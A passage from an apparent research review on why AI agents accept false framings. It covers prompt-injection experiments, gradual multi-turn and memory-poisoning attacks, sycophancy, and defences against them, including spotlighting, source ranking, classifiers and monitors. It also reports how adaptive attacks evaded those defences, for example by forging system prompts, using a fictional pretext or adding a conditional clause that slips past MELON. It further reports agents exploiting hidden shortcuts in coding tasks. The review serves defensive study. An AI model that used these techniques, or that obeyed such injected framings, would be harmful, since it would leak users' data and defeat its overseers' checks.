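| A role testing systems by finding exploits | 10% | 2% | 0% | 18% |

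The fifth model, GPT-4.1, never took the shortcut in 1,850 trials, although it solved the programming tasks correctly. It did not look outside the project's directory.

Describing the work as a coding challenge raised Claude's exploitation rate to only 4%, about a tenth of the rate for the puzzle, so playfulness and competition don't explain the pattern. An instruction to check for hidden files produced a rate of 18%, while an instruction to list every file on the system produced no exploitation. In each pair, the more effective sentence suggested that hidden things were part of the job. This fits the earlier idea that agents judge an action by whether it belongs to their task.

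The puzzle sentence both renamed the activity and hinted at hidden clues, and Mouzouni did not separate these two changes. The version about hidden jokes kept the ordinary role of a software engineer and still reached 22%, so the hint probably accounts for a good part of the effect.

Other kinds of sentence had no detectable effect on Claude. Its rate stayed between 0% and 2% when the prompt promised a bonus, threatened dismissal, praised the agent's brilliance or said that finding weaknesses would improve security. It also stayed in that range when the prompt described the system as a sandbox or said that nothing would persist, which is evidence, at least for this kind of task, against LayerX's view that agents misbehave because they think their actions have no consequences. However, with 50 trials per sentence, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true rate of 5%.

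In the incidents described earlier, attackers told agents that they were in a safe environment and gave them a harmful task. A claim of safety might make an agent more likely to accept a harmful command without prompting it to search for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned.

The agent's ability also limited the puzzle's effect. When a single command would reveal the secret that served as the shortcut, Claude went for it in 68% of the puzzle trials, 80% of the contest trials and 12% of trials with no special framing. When it had to find and interpret a configuration file, the rates were 2% and 4%.

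These numbers are approximate because a trial counted as exploitation if any of the agent's commands contained a word associated with the shortcut. The count could include an agent that only inspected the file and miss one that avoided the words. Newer models had lower rates. Averaged over the five most effective sentences, the rate fell from 9.2% for o4-mini (April 2025) to 6.8% for GPT-5-mini and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026). The smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored zero, perhaps because it could not work out the shortcut.

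The puzzle prompts were hardly deceptive by Goffman's test. They came through the operator's channel, and the system did contain something hidden. Mouzouni did not test whether the same sentence would work if an outsider planted it in a file.

### The wording and position of an injected message

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, did put the false account where an outsider could, in the output of a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, worked on 20 office tasks, such as finding a report or checking a calendar. An injected message asked it to do something harmful, for example to send data to a stranger or delete a file. The requested action stayed the same for each task, but Rashidi presented it in four ways:

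| Presentation | Attacks that succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The agent has entered a new mode in which the action is required | 15 |
| An urgent order from an authority | 12 |
| A step that would make the answer more helpful to the user | 11 |
| A plain request with no reason | 5 |

Rashidi compared the other three only with the order from an authority and found no statistically significant difference. The plain request came closest to significance, at p = 0.054. The largest gap is between the plain request and the new mode, and Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi also used, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for those counts. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it deserves less confidence, but it suggests that a declared change of situation can matter. It also shows that a quarter of the attacks needed no story.

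In a separate experiment, Rashidi kept the urgent order and moved it to later tool results. The attack then had to pass two hurdles, because the agent had to reach the message before it could obey it:

success at position d = P(reaches the message at d) × P(obeys it, having reached it)

| Tool result carrying the message | Agents that reached it | Of those, agents that obeyed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
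| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline occurred because agents finished before they reached the message. No task needed more than three tools, so the last two rows are weak evidence about longer tasks. Allowing agents three, five or seven turns made almost no difference to success at the first three positions.

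The agents that did reach a later message were also less likely to obey it. Rashidi suggests that by the third result an agent has formed a coherent picture of its task, and a foreign instruction has to compete with that picture. Seven agents are far too few to establish this, and longer tasks may differ in other ways.

Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the messages. When the message was in the first tool result, the model used no tools in nine of the 20 tasks, so it was safe partly because it was not doing an agent's work. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and still did not comply.

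Rashidi also noticed that attacks worked better when the requested action resembled the task. An agent that had just found a financial report was willing to send it to a supposed regulator, but no attack persuaded an agent drafting a thank-you note to copy it secretly to an outsider. Rashidi did not deliberately vary this resemblance, but the observation fits the results of the coding experiment. The false account seems to work best when it makes the harmful act look like the next step of the agent's task.

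### Situations built over several turns

An agent's established understanding of its task may protect it against a stray instruction, but offers little protection if the attacker created that understanding. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, splits a malicious task into parts and gets the agent to carry them out over several turns. An attacking model adjusts each step to the agent's previous response. When the attack arrived through the agent's tools while the agent worked on another task, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, the success rate reached about 90% by the third turn.

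More turns also give an attacker more chances and more information, so this rise can't be attributed to gradual escalation alone. But adding turns helped more than letting the attacker spend more effort rewriting its messages, which suggests that spreading the task out has some value of its own.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) builds its test attacks on the same principle. A blunt command in a tool result is easy to detect and rarely diverts an agent, so these attacks use a series of tool results to move the agent gradually from the user's task to the attacker's. Successful examples go into a library that the attacking model can learn from.

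Gradual attacks avoid any sudden change that could expose them. Each step departs only slightly from the one before, and no bracket marks where the user's task ends and the attacker's begins. The method uses the agent's own earlier steps to make the next one seem natural, whereas the persona drift described earlier depended mostly on the user's latest message.

### False entries in an agent's memory

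Attacks on an agent's memory can outlast the conversation in which they began. An agent's context can hold only so much text, so agents that work for long periods save notes about facts, past work and their users' preferences, and retrieve them when they seem relevant. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on these notes, gives the example of an email containing an instruction about an invoice. If the agent's memory system saves this instruction as one of the user's preferences, the agent will apply it to every future invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the context.

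Saving the email's content to memory changes its apparent source. When the agent first reads the email, a role tag identifies it as outside material, though a model may easily overlook the tag. The saved note may contain only the claim that the user prefers invoices handled a certain way. Even an agent that follows role tags perfectly could then misidentify the source, unless the memory system also recorded it. The attacker no longer has to maintain the fabrication because the agent carries it from one session to the next.

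*MemoryDojo* contains 155 multi-session histories in four areas of work. It tests attacks on five memory systems, and their success varies substantially from system to system. The danger therefore depends partly on the software that decides what to save and retrieve, and a model that resists injections in a single session may be less safe with a memory system that makes those decisions poorly.

A few false records in an agent's memory can be enough to mislead it. *MemMorph* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker adds three false records to 300 genuine ones, either directly or through a conversation with the agent, to influence which tools it chooses. The false records are about 1% of the total, but the agent retrieves only records that look relevant to its current task. If the false ones match that task closely, they could make up most of what it retrieves.

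### Accepting the user's account

When the attacker is the user, a false situation may need little preparation, because models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' work on social sycophancy, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), broadens the idea to include accepting a user's framing of a problem as well as agreeing with stated opinions. For instance, if someone asks how to deal with a disloyal colleague, a model may give advice without questioning whether the colleague is disloyal.

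How users phrase a claim affects how readily models go along with it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews findings by Wang and colleagues that a user's opinion can override what a model knows, whether or not the user claims expertise. First-person opinions had more influence than those attributed to someone else. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments with a similar result, in which models were also much less sycophantic in response to users' questions than to their statements.

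The kind of conversation a prompt sets up can change a model's answer without any new argument, and it can matter even more than the phrasing. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with opposing positions on the same topics. On topics that invited sycophancy, the model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends. Agreement was 5% with no such set-up and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment.

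These experiments measured what models said, not how readily an agent would act on a user's false account. Most of the users they imitate are also sincere. A person who wrongly believes that a colleague is disloyal has not fabricated anything. But the same readiness to accept a user's account would help an impostor who claims to work for a security firm.

### What fraud victims describe

People also accept false accounts, and sociologists have used Goffman's concepts to study how. In *Frames of Fraud*, Burgard and Schlembach (2013) analysed interviews with 30 victims of internet fraud in Austria, aged 29 to 73. Twelve had paid for goods that were wrong, damaged or never delivered. Others had fallen for downloads with hidden fees, fake job offers or fake lottery wins.

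Burgard and Schlembach treat fraud as an exploitative fabrication and divide it into three stages. In the first, "getting hooked on", victims become less cautious because they are offered something they want. In the second, "staying attuned", the fraudster keeps doubt from breaking the illusion, often with the victim's help. The third, "cooling out", begins when victims realise they have been defrauded and try to return to ordinary life. They may complain, blame themselves, warn friends or resolve to be more careful, but only six of the 30 victims in the study went to the police.

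One man received an email that appeared to come from a lawyer, saying that his brother in Spain had died and left him money. He did have a brother there but was not in contact with him. He searched online for the lawyer, found that such a person existed, and sent more than 1,000 euros. His check was sensible, but it showed only that the lawyer existed, not that the lawyer had written the email. A fraudster can use a real lawyer's name, so the search was about as likely to succeed if the story was false as if it was true. An agent makes the same mistake if it confirms that a company exists and concludes that the company sent the message.

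Victims also explained away signs of trouble. When goods did not arrive, they supposed that the seller was on holiday or needed more time. Goffman discussed this problem in "The Vulnerabilities of Experience", a chapter of *Frame Analysis*. He used the term "frame trap" for a situation in which each new piece of evidence, and even attempts to correct a wrong view, seem to confirm it. If a mental hospital holds a patient by mistake, for example, the staff may take his protests as a symptom. Goffman also saw that deceivers have the most reason to fake the evidence people trust most.

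In the BioShocking attack, the agents could have taken the repository as a sign that the game had ended, but they treated it as the next stage. Such a trap is easy to build because the model rereads the false account in its context at every step and interprets each new result in light of it. An attacker could also say in advance that any warnings are part of the game. Neither LayerX nor Anthropic tested whether deceived agents actually defend a false view in this way or simply carry out the next instruction.

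Heritage and Clayman (2012) describe the sociologist Melvin Pollner's explanation of how people protect basic assumptions. Someone who counts a group of objects and gets an impossible total will suppose that somebody removed an object as a trick, or that two objects merged, rather than abandon arithmetic. The browser agents, by contrast, adapted to false arithmetic within a few moves. This was a reasonable way to play the puzzle, since the page did reward wrong answers, but a suspicious human player might also have wondered why anyone would build such a page.

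Burgard and Schlembach's three stages fit agents only in part. The researchers already had the scheme when they began their interviews, and they spoke only to people who had been defrauded, so they could not compare victims with people who saw through a similar fraud. The stages also rest on motives that an agent may lack. One victim badly wanted a new phone and paid 300 euros for a parcel that contained a used car light. The agents in the BioShocking attack wanted, at most, to finish a task someone else had given them. In Mouzouni's experiment, promises and threats had no detectable effect. The first stage can also be much shorter for an agent, because a fraudster has to draw a human victim away from friends and common sense, while an agent often starts work with nobody to ask.

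The third stage differs most. The person the fraudster deceived lost his own money and could learn from it. When an agent hands over credentials, the loss falls on the user or her employer, and without a record, the agent will be just as trusting in its next session. The user may not even know that there is anything to recover from. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Goffman considered a frame clear once each participant had a workably correct view of what was going on and, usually, of how the others saw it. An agent that recognises the trick halfway through and returns to its work without telling anyone has corrected only its own view.

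## Defences that look for signs of manipulation in the text

A deceived agent seldom notices the deception by itself, so developers have tried to help it by changing how the text it reads is handled. Some mark the parts that outsiders wrote or train the model to rank its sources. Others run a detector over incoming material or try to separate the requested action from the story around it. All of these methods work only if the context contains some trace of the manipulation.

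The table below compares these defences on the four cases in which a company's email assistant sent confidential notes to an outsider: the open story, the false purpose, the forged message and the declared game. The defences' designers do not use these categories, so the last column is inferred from what each defence examines.

| Defence | What goes in | What it computes | Cases it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
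| Source marking | Outside text, altered so that its origin shows | Nothing separate, since the agent itself reads the marks | Forged message, declared game |
| Training to rank sources | The whole context, with its role tags | The agent's ordinary response | All four, if a higher-ranking rule forbids the act |
| Injection classifier | Incoming text, often without the user's request | A probability that the text contains an injection | Forged message and declared game, if they resemble known attacks |
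| Activation monitor | The agent's hidden states as it reads | Whether the agent's task has changed | Forged message, declared game |
| Goal–framing separation | The hidden states produced by a prompt | How unusual the framing is | A story used as a pretext, perhaps the declared game |

None of these defences can establish that the auditor in the false-purpose case does not exist.

### Marking outside text

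Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Software changes outside text so that the model can recognise its origin, and developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow any instructions in the changed text. The method has three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, which marks the text throughout. Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which doesn't look like an ordinary instruction.

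Delimiters are brackets in Goffman's sense and are as easy to fake as other brackets. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learned which symbols serve as delimiters could insert them into the text. Datamarking has no end point to forge, and software can delete the special character from incoming text before marking the text with it.

To test the three versions, the researchers wrote 1,000 documents that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without protection, the attack worked roughly 50% to 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. On question answering, the attack still worked 8% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four language benchmarks,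 but encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks, and only GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

These models date from 2023, and the attack was not adapted to the defence. Google's engineers later adapted spotlighting for email by inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases, which made the model less likely to read them as commands. The engineers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

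That finding undercuts the reasoning of Hines and colleagues, who intended the marks to show the model where text came from. If the marks work by garbling the commands, the model may be no better at identifying sources than before, and the garbling would do little against an attack that contains no familiar command phrase.

*StruQ* (2024) trains a model to treat the developer's prompt and outside data differently. Software places the two in separate parts of a structured query, and the training uses queries in this format, starting with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. The paper reports that the trained model resisted a wide class of handwritten injections, including some adapted to the defence, and did better than before against attacks written by optimisation programs.

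### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to give some channels more authority than others. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy (Wallace et al., 2024) was an early version that covered system prompts, user messages and tool outputs. SecAlign and its open-weight successor, Meta SecAlign, use preference optimisation. This means training the model on pairs of answers to the same input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

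A reliable ranking of instructions would help even when nothing in the text reveals the attacker. With the company's ban in the system prompt, a model that always put that prompt first would keep the notes inside the firm in all four cases, whether or not the auditor existed or the story was sincere. But the company would have to foresee the harm and write a rule against it.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found that the ranking was unreliable. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory demands about form. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They tested each pair both ways round, swapping which demand was in the system message, which gave 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more realistic version of each prompt. A program checked which demand the response satisfied.

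The six models followed a single demand 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message and the user made conflicting demands, the models followed the system message in only 9.6% (Qwen) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of responses on average. Adding an explicit order to always follow the system's demand raised the best result to 63.8%, which GPT-4o reached on the short prompts. Larger models were not reliably better, and most models strongly preferred particular demands regardless of which source made them.

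The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 70B mentioned it most often, in about 20% of responses, but in those responses it still obeyed the user alone more often than the system alone (38% against 31%). When GPT-4o mentioned a conflict, it hardly ever sided with the user, but about half the time it satisfied neither demand. Recognising that two sources disagree is therefore not enough to settle which one should take priority.

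These were harmless conflicts in which nobody lied, and a model may follow a security rule more strictly than a word count. All six models are also old. Still, the open story and the false purpose depend on this relation between system and user, so a model that treats the two as equals has no firm reason to keep the notes private. Fine-tuning improved the ranking only modestly.

Newer training methods have a related weakness. Edelman and colleagues showed that training a model against either misleading wording or forged markers can leave it vulnerable to the other. Ranking sources helps little if the model misjudges which source a piece of text came from.

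### Detectors for injected text

A detector examines text before it reaches the agent and leaves the agent itself unchanged. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three with similar designs: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard. Each is a version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The detector labels each text as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software blocks any text labelled unsafe.

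A detector that scans text for signs of manipulation is easy to add to an existing product, but it classifies wording and has little information about the situation. In one attack that got past Protect AI's detector, an injected note presented deleting a file as a routine step under company policy. Out of context, the note is ordinary office prose. It is an attack only if the company has no such policy or the writer had no right to invoke it, and the detector could not check either condition. A detector strict enough to stop such notes would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

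Activation monitors examine the numbers an agent's model computes internally instead of the words. Damianakis and Psounis list two: TaskTracker, which looks for drift away from the agent's task, and Attention Tracker, which follows the model's attention. The role probes described earlier also use internal states, but they estimate who seems to be speaking rather than whether the agent has drifted from its task.

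This approach suits the declared game well. A web page can announce a game in friendly language, but the attack succeeds only if the assistant stops summarising and starts playing. The measure of shifted attention that Gupta and Tembey tested works on the same principle.

Drift is harder to detect when the harmful act looks like part of the job. An injected note that presents a leak as a step towards the user's goal may cause only a slight change of task. In the false-purpose case there is no drift, because the user asked for the leak from the start. A monitor may also flag a legitimate change of task, such as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

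### Separating the goal from the framing

Jailbreaks pose a different problem because the user disguises the goal of their own message. *Hiding in Plain Text* represents such a message as X = S(G, F), where G is the goal, F is the framing and S is the process that combines them into a prompt. If the goal is to learn how to hotwire a car, the framing might be a request for help with a film script.

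The goal determines a task T, which has rewards r_T and penalties b_T. Each is a list of k numbers, one for every consideration that bears on whether to answer. The framing supplies a list of weights ω(F), and the model computes

Π(X) = ω(F)ᵀ(r_T − b_T)

The model complies if Π(X), the weighted sum of its considerations, is greater than a learned threshold U. Suppose usefulness has a net value of 3, danger has a net value of −5, and the threshold is zero. If both weights are 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If framing the request as a film script reduces the weight on danger to 0.2, the total becomes 3 − 1 = 2 and the model complies, although the goal is the same. The researchers took this account from work on human attitudes. Their experiments test a detection method and do not measure the weights.

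Nobody can observe G and F directly, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful and harmless prompts, changing either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. With the plain goals added, this gave 6,269 prompts, from which the researchers formed about 87,000 pairs that shared a goal and 89,000 that shared a framing.

They then trained a small network, ReDAct, on the hidden states of a model whose own weights did not change. ReDAct turns each hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. It learns by minimising a sum of three penalties:

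L = L_contrastive + λ_orth · L_orth + λ_recon · L_recon

The contrastive penalty falls when prompts with the same goal have similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals have dissimilar ones. It applies the same rule to framings and their vectors. L_orth discourages overlap between the goal and framing vectors, and L_recon encourages the two together to preserve the information in the original hidden state. The constants λ weight L_orth and L_recon.

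The separation was only partial, especially for the framing vector. On Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vector, the framing explained 22% and the goal 18%. The researchers argue that some overlap is unavoidable because not every goal fits every framing, and that removing too much of it could discard useful information.

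Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It learns the normal range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts, measures how far a new prompt falls outside that range, and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds the 95th percentile. One variant reads the model's last layer. The other uses 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts to select the layer that best separates the two. The table compares their accuracy with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states. The last column gives the selected-layer variant's accuracy on goal categories absent from the prompts used to set its normal range.

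| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
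| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

The selected-layer variant beat JBShield on every model, though by only one point on Llama 3. The researchers expected it to handle new goals because it ignores the goal vector, and on three models its accuracy rose slightly when the goals were new. But accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 94%, the best result, to 65%, and accuracy on Vicuna 13B fell to 59%. The models are small, and nobody wrote the test prompts to evade this detector.

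The formula also shows why the method cannot deal with a false purpose. It treats the penalty b_T as a property of the task, so the framing can make the penalty more or less prominent but cannot change it. Whether sending the notes to an auditor is harmful depends on whether the auditor exists, yet every quantity in the calculation could be the same for an honest user and a liar.

The method is better suited to stories used as a pretext, though the framing alone doesn't show whether the user is a novelist or an impostor. A model can sometimes separate a story from its harmful content without an extra detector. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a user who wanted a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but left out the call's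 script, on the grounds that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

The same model did less well when a user kept giving new reasons for requesting a list of political supporters with invented identities. It refused every version of the request, but while refusing, it described how someone could put such a list together.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the results so far come from attacks written before the defence existed or without regard to it. Nasr and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker studies the defence and keeps trying. They separately attacked each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

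Nasr and colleagues used four attacks that all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the most successful texts to write the next batch. The first attack calculated from the model's internals which tokens to change. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third was a genetic search in which a language model repeatedly altered the most successful texts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants.

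| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the context | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
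| StruQ | Trains the model on structured queries | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text disrupts a dummy task | Reinforcement learning | Evaded every time |
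| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

For comparison, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. The percentages in the table cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all on the same benchmark.

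The Spotlighting result is also narrower than it seems, because the version that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. The result does not show how well datamarking or encoding would withstand the same search.

Several of the successful attacks supplied a false frame, which varied with the defence. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so the attacker presented the harmful action as a necessary first step in fulfilling that request, and the reminder then helped the attack. Attacks on StruQ mostly impersonated the system prompt. A successful attack on RPO asked for dangerous information as material for a spy thriller, which is a familiar kind of fabricated keying.

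People did even better than the programs. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful attacks form separate clusters, one for each way of constructing them, which could explain the gap. There are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no program can try them all. A program that makes small changes to a known attack tends to stay in the same cluster, whereas a person whose forged system message fails can try a story instead.

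Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attack programs plenty of computing power and, when the defence was a classifier, its confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who sends one email to an unknown company has neither. The results show that these defences are not robust, but a company cannot use them to estimate how often an attack on its own agent will succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a larger defence, because detectors take few resources to run and block unsophisticated attacks.

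### Would a judge with a different task do better?

Some systems ask a second language model to judge whether a text is manipulative. The judge has to read the text too, so a false account that deceives the agent might also deceive the judge. Researchers face a similar problem when they use models to score attacks. These models can be fooled or gamed, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

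The usual reply is that a judge does not have to do the agent's job, so a story written to manipulate the agent may not work on the judge. Similarly, a false inheritance story is aimed at the supposed heir, and a bank clerk who is only counting the money has no reason to be influenced by it. Two of the 12 defences relied on this idea.

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under examination. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the text has probably taken control of the detector. Nasr and colleagues defeated this defence with text that redefined the agent's task. The agent was supposed to decide whether a message was positive or negative, and the injected text presented that judgement as evidence for deciding whether the message was spam. The agent then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, while the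 detector kept repeating its key because the text redefined only the agent's task, which the detector wasn't doing.

MELON runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records which tools the agent calls. In the second, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes one of the same calls again, the tool results must have prompted it, since the user's request is no longer there. Against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, the attacking program found texts that worked only in the first run, even though it had no information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking program a description of how MELON worked, it learned to add a condition that a model that was only summarising should disregard the instructions.

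Neither the worry nor the reply explains how these defences failed. The attacker only had to make sure the judge found nothing to report, and did not have to deceive it in the same way as the agent. Giving the judge a different task makes it harder to recruit, but also less likely to notice an attack specific to the agent's task.

Giving the judge less to read involves a similar trade-off. A judge that sees only the incoming text is not exposed to any story the attacker built up over earlier turns, but it cannot check a request against what the user wanted. A detector missed the note about deleting a file for this reason. It is more promising to withhold the attacker's words and show the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, an approach that leads towards designs that restrict what an agent may do.

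When a false approval looks the same as a genuine one, the limit that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian identified applies whatever task or context is chosen.

### Robustness figures from 2026

Developers now publish their own measurements, which can differ greatly for a single model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two main tests.

The first is a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios in coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing those that worked on many different models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most other models were between 24%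 and 53%.

The benchmark reuses earlier attacks, so it measures resistance to methods that have already worked elsewhere. Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on it because the attacks fit them more closely, and Anthropic leaves these models out of the comparison. Anthropic's safety filters diverted 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no noticeable difference to the attacks' success.

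In the second test, Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
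|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had beaten Opus 5 easily on the fixed attacks, but it did much worse against Shade. Even with the probes, which cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, the attacker eventually succeeded in almost half the scenarios.

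If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly break every scenario. Nine scenarios were not broken, so the weakness is concentrated in some situations and absent or rare in others. The 9.26% average therefore understates the risk for a company whose agent works in one of the weak situations.

Anthropic considers the test severe, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers risk discovery when they try repeatedly. But the test was lenient in another respect, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. An attacker that adapted to Fable 5.1 might have found more successful attacks.

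Attack success also depends on the agent's task and interface. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. The contrast was sharper for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, tests that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that all 200 attempts against it failed in a constrained coding environment. Through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

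Public competitions produce low attack success rates for another reason. Damianakis and Psounis give a rate of about 2% for LLMail-Inject and a second contest, the SaTML CTF, but this average includes everyone's failed experiments and does not measure what the best entrant could do. They report broad agreement among specialists that prompt injection can be contained but not solved in practice, a view that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have expressed publicly.

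All these tests concern instructions from outsiders, not users who lie about their purpose, and better resistance to outsiders' instructions may not bring better resistance to users' lies. In a separate assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

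## Checks outside the text and limits on what a deceived agent can do

The traveller on the platform can pause, ask a guard or look at her suitcase. These checks can expose the deception because the thieves control what happens in front of her, but not the guard's answer or the place where she left her suitcase.

*The Anchoring of Activity*, the eighth chapter of Goffman's *Frame Analysis*, examines the links between an activity and the world around it, which make such checks possible. The people and objects in a staged scene exist before and after it, which Goffman called resource continuity. A real auditor, for example, has a contract with the company and a history of invoices, which nobody can create by writing an email. Goffman also described a person–role formula, the relation between a person and the part they play. Someone may really be an employee and still have no right to speak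 for the company.

Goffman's discussion of unconnectedness helps explain why checks can fail. People assume that most of what goes on around an activity has nothing to do with it. A traveller may assume this about the man standing next to her suitcase, and a thief can exploit that assumption. An agent that checks one web page against another similarly assumes that the two are unconnected, but one attacker may have written both.

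### Why people stop and ask

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares a language model with a drive-through restaurant worker whose customer orders a burger and asks for the money in the till. The essay attributes the worker's refusal to instinct, norms learned from dealing with other people, and training in procedures and approvals. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. An unsure worker can ask the boss, whereas a model tends to decide by itself. According to the essay, models are overconfident and eager to please because of choices made in training, and they lack the interruption reflex because of a deficiency in engineering. Developers may therefore be able to correct these faults.

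These human defences can fail too. One example in the essay is a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers had bosses and procedures, but a long call kept them believing his story. Hanging up and ringing the police station would have exposed the lie. The essay has no measurements to support its conclusion that models are far more gullible than people.

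### Establishing who is speaking

Software can identify the sender of a message much more reliably than a model can. The user logs in or signs a message with a secret key, and the program around the model admits only verified messages to the user's channel. But the model may still mistake an email for the user's words, so the program that carries out the model's actions must also block any that the verified user did not authorise.

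OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give its holder access to a system without establishing which actions the holder is allowed to take. In Goffman's terms, the credential identifies the person but not their role.

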